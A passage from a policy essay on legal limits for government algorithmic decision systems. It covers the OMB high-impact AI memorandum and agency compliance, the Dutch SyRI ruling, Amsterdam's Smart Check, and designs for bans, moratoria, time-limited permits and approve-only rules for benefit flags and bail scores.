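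A use of AI is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. The definition applies with or without human oversight, so it covers decision-support tools. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when agencies use it to detect benefit fraud, decide eligibility for benefits, or inform decisions about bail and pretrial release.

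The minimum safeguards include testing before launch, continued monitoring, training for operators, and a chance for those affected to appeal. The agency must also provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases". Formally, an agency with unsuitable oversight has to stop using the system. But OMB does not define "suitable" or require agencies to measure how many errors reviewers catch. An agency could probably comply by recording who the reviewers are and what training they received.

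The order has several exceptions:

- An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard if it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year.
- Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer approves them.
- Intelligence agencies do not have to follow the safeguards, and the memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems.
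- Software that only follows rules written by people does not count as AI, which would exclude simple averaging like Robodebt's.

OMB can ask agencies for evidence of compliance, but the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so someone whom a federal model wrongly flags for fraud can't sue under it.

Agencies responded to the 3 April 2026 deadline in different ways. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to development, and reported on its safeguards for the other 90. The Department of Energy relabelled two tools as not high-impact, so they no longer needed safeguards. Waivers were rare, perhaps because relabelling a tool is easier than obtaining a waiver for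 it.

The Department of Homeland Security updated its AI inventory only in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that one of its agencies had downgraded an identity tool for travellers without explanation and deleted its earlier description of the tool's safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to pilot status.

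The department did justify another downgrade, saying that the output of a visa database search, which uses facial recognition, was not a principal basis for any decision. OMB's wording is weak here because, although human oversight doesn't formally affect whether a use is high-impact, an agency can still argue that officials treat the output as just one consideration among many. The government's personnel agency may have made this weakness worse. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), it advised in August that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, although OMB's list presumes that pre-employment screening is.

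ICE also retired its Hurricane Score, the system in these records most like a bail score. Since 2019, it had rated non-citizens living in the community during their cases from one to five, with higher numbers indicating a higher predicted risk of absconding. ICE gave no public reason for retiring it. An outside researcher guessed that the score had not helped, but nobody has shown that the memorandum, or any failure by officials to correct the score, led to its retirement.

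### SyRI and Amsterdam

The Dutch government used another system, SyRI, to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. It combined employment, benefit, debt, education and housing records from several agencies and calculated a risk score with a secret algorithm. If SyRI flagged someone, the relevant agency had up to two years to open an investigation. The government used it mainly in low-income neighbourhoods.

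On 5 February 2020, a court in The Hague held that SyRI violated people's right to privacy because they could not find out how it calculated their scores and so could not challenge them. Human Rights Watch's *How the EU’s Flawed Artificial Intelligence Regulation Endangers the Social Safety Net* reports that the government decided not to appeal and stopped using SyRI that April.

SyRI only selected people for investigation, so the ruling applied to software that did not make the final decision. Even if investigators had cleared every innocent person SyRI selected, the privacy problem would have remained. The ruling left the government free to try again with a more transparent system, and Human Rights Watch describes later concern about a bill that might revive risk scoring. People also depended on somebody bringing the case because, as Popescu Ljungholm notes, SyRI's targets did not know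 that it had assessed them.

In 2023, Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, without a court order. The city had adjusted the model after early tests showed bias. In a live pilot that year, it showed bias against different groups from those in the earlier tests and did not outperform caseworkers.

Of all these cities and agencies, Amsterdam came closest to making the comparison a good law would require, because it compared the software with the people who would otherwise have done the work. But nothing required the city to make that comparison or act on it, and a later city government could decide differently.

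### The benefit flag and the bail score

Each limit would apply differently to the two running examples, the flag and the score. The table assumes that both are in use where the limit applies, and it uses the version of New York's act that the governor first signed.

| Limit | Flag on a benefit claim | Bail score |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, social scoring | Banned if it causes harm by using unrelated data, or if the consequences are disproportionate | Probably allowed if it uses only court records |
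| AI Act, crime prediction | Possibly banned if it predicts fraud from a profile alone | Unsettled for new crimes, probably allowed for missed hearings |
| French ruling | Allowed if an official decides the claim | Not covered |
| German rules | Not covered if it only selects a claim for review | Not covered |
| New York, 2024 | Allowed only with human review | Not covered, because courts are exempt |
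| OMB memorandum | Presumed high-impact | Presumed high-impact, but only for federal agencies |
| SyRI ruling | Unlawful if the score is too secret to challenge | Same reasoning could apply to a secret score |

It is unclear whether the AI Act bans scores that predict new crimes using only age and criminal history, such as the Public Safety Assessment. Turning those facts into a prediction about someone is a form of profiling, which counts towards a ban. But convictions are also verifiable facts, and the Act lists some tools for predicting reoffending as high-risk, so it does not ban them all.

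Most of these limits do not cover the bail score because lawmakers wrote them for administrative agencies and because a judge always makes the final decision. OMB names bail, but it does not control the state and local courts where most American bail hearings take place. The limits may therefore give less protection to someone who could be jailed than to someone whose benefit advance could be delayed by a day.

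None of the laws and rulings above requires a ban when a system's reviewers fail a test of their oversight. OMB's memorandum comes nearest, because it treats unsuitable oversight as non-compliance and requires agencies to stop using non-compliant systems. The AI Act could have a similar effect once its high-risk duties apply, since a deployer will have to suspend a system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. In both cases, an agency that never measures how well its reviewers perform is unlikely to discover that it should stop using a system.

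### How long a restriction lasts and what it leaves

A legislature that wanted to add this trigger would have to choose what happens when reviewers fail. A permanent ban is the simplest to enforce, because an inspector only has to show that the agency uses the system. Critics can object that software and reviewers both improve, so a ban that makes sense now may deprive people of a useful system in five years. This objection is weaker when the use itself is wrong or no reviewer could know the answer. Legislatures can also amend a permanent ban, as the EU did when it added to the Article 5 list.

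A moratorium stops a system until a set date or until someone meets a condition. If there is a set date, the agency only has to wait. If the condition is that the agency produce evidence, it may be unable to do so, because nobody can test how judges respond to a score while the moratorium bars judges from seeing it.

A moratorium could let an agency run the software without acting on its output. A court, for example, could calculate each defendant's score, keep it sealed, and later compare the scores with what the released defendants did. This would test how well the score predicts behaviour, but not how it affects judges' decisions. Testing that effect would require an exception to the moratorium for a randomised trial like Dane County's, with a cap on the number of defendants.

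Time-limited permits let an agency use a system but require it to justify the system again when the permit expires. They are the most natural place to add the missing trigger for a restriction, because the law could bar renewal unless the reviewers had passed a test on the agency's own cases. Agencies may object that repeated testing is expensive and that they can't plan around software they might lose. A longer permit reduces both problems but lets errors accumulate. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a month and a fault makes 2% of them wrong, a two-year permit allows 4,800 wrong decisions before the permit comes up for renewal. The law would therefore also need a way to suspend a permit early.

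Renewal can also become a formality, or an agency can avoid it by relabelling the system, as ICE did when it moved its licence plate reader back to a pilot. The permit should end automatically unless an independent body renews it. The law should also bar a new pilot of a system already in regular use.

A legislature can also limit software to favourable decisions, so that it may grant a benefit but not refuse one. Taxpayers might object to paying claims that nobody has checked. Suppose software approves 8,000 requests for a benefit advance in a month, and 1% of them are wrong. At £570 each, the 80 wrong payments come to about £46,000. Checking every request for 15 minutes would take 2,000 hours, or about 14 full-time staff, who would cost about £47,000 a month at £40,000 a year each. At that error rate, checking everything would cost slightly more than it saved, even if staff caught every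 wrong payment and the agency could otherwise recover none of the money. At 3%, checking would be well worth the cost, so the agency would need to keep measuring the error rate on a random sample of approvals.

Claimants whom the software does not approve wait longer, and the official who opens their file knows that the software did not approve them. Even if the law bars software from refusing anyone, that knowledge could lead officials to refuse them. A control group like DWP's would reduce this problem. The law could also set a deadline after which the agency must pay unless an official has found a reason not to, so that the agency rather than the claimant bears the consequences of a backlog.

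This form of restriction is harder to use for bail because releasing a defendant may endanger someone else. A legislature could let software order release only for minor charges, where it has already decided that detention is rarely justified, and leave every other case to a judge. Some defendants could then avoid a night in jail waiting for a hearing. But the judge would know that everyone still waiting had failed to qualify for automatic release. A court could not easily hide this with an equivalent of DWP's control group, because holding low-risk defendants for a hearing would deny them the benefit of automatic release.
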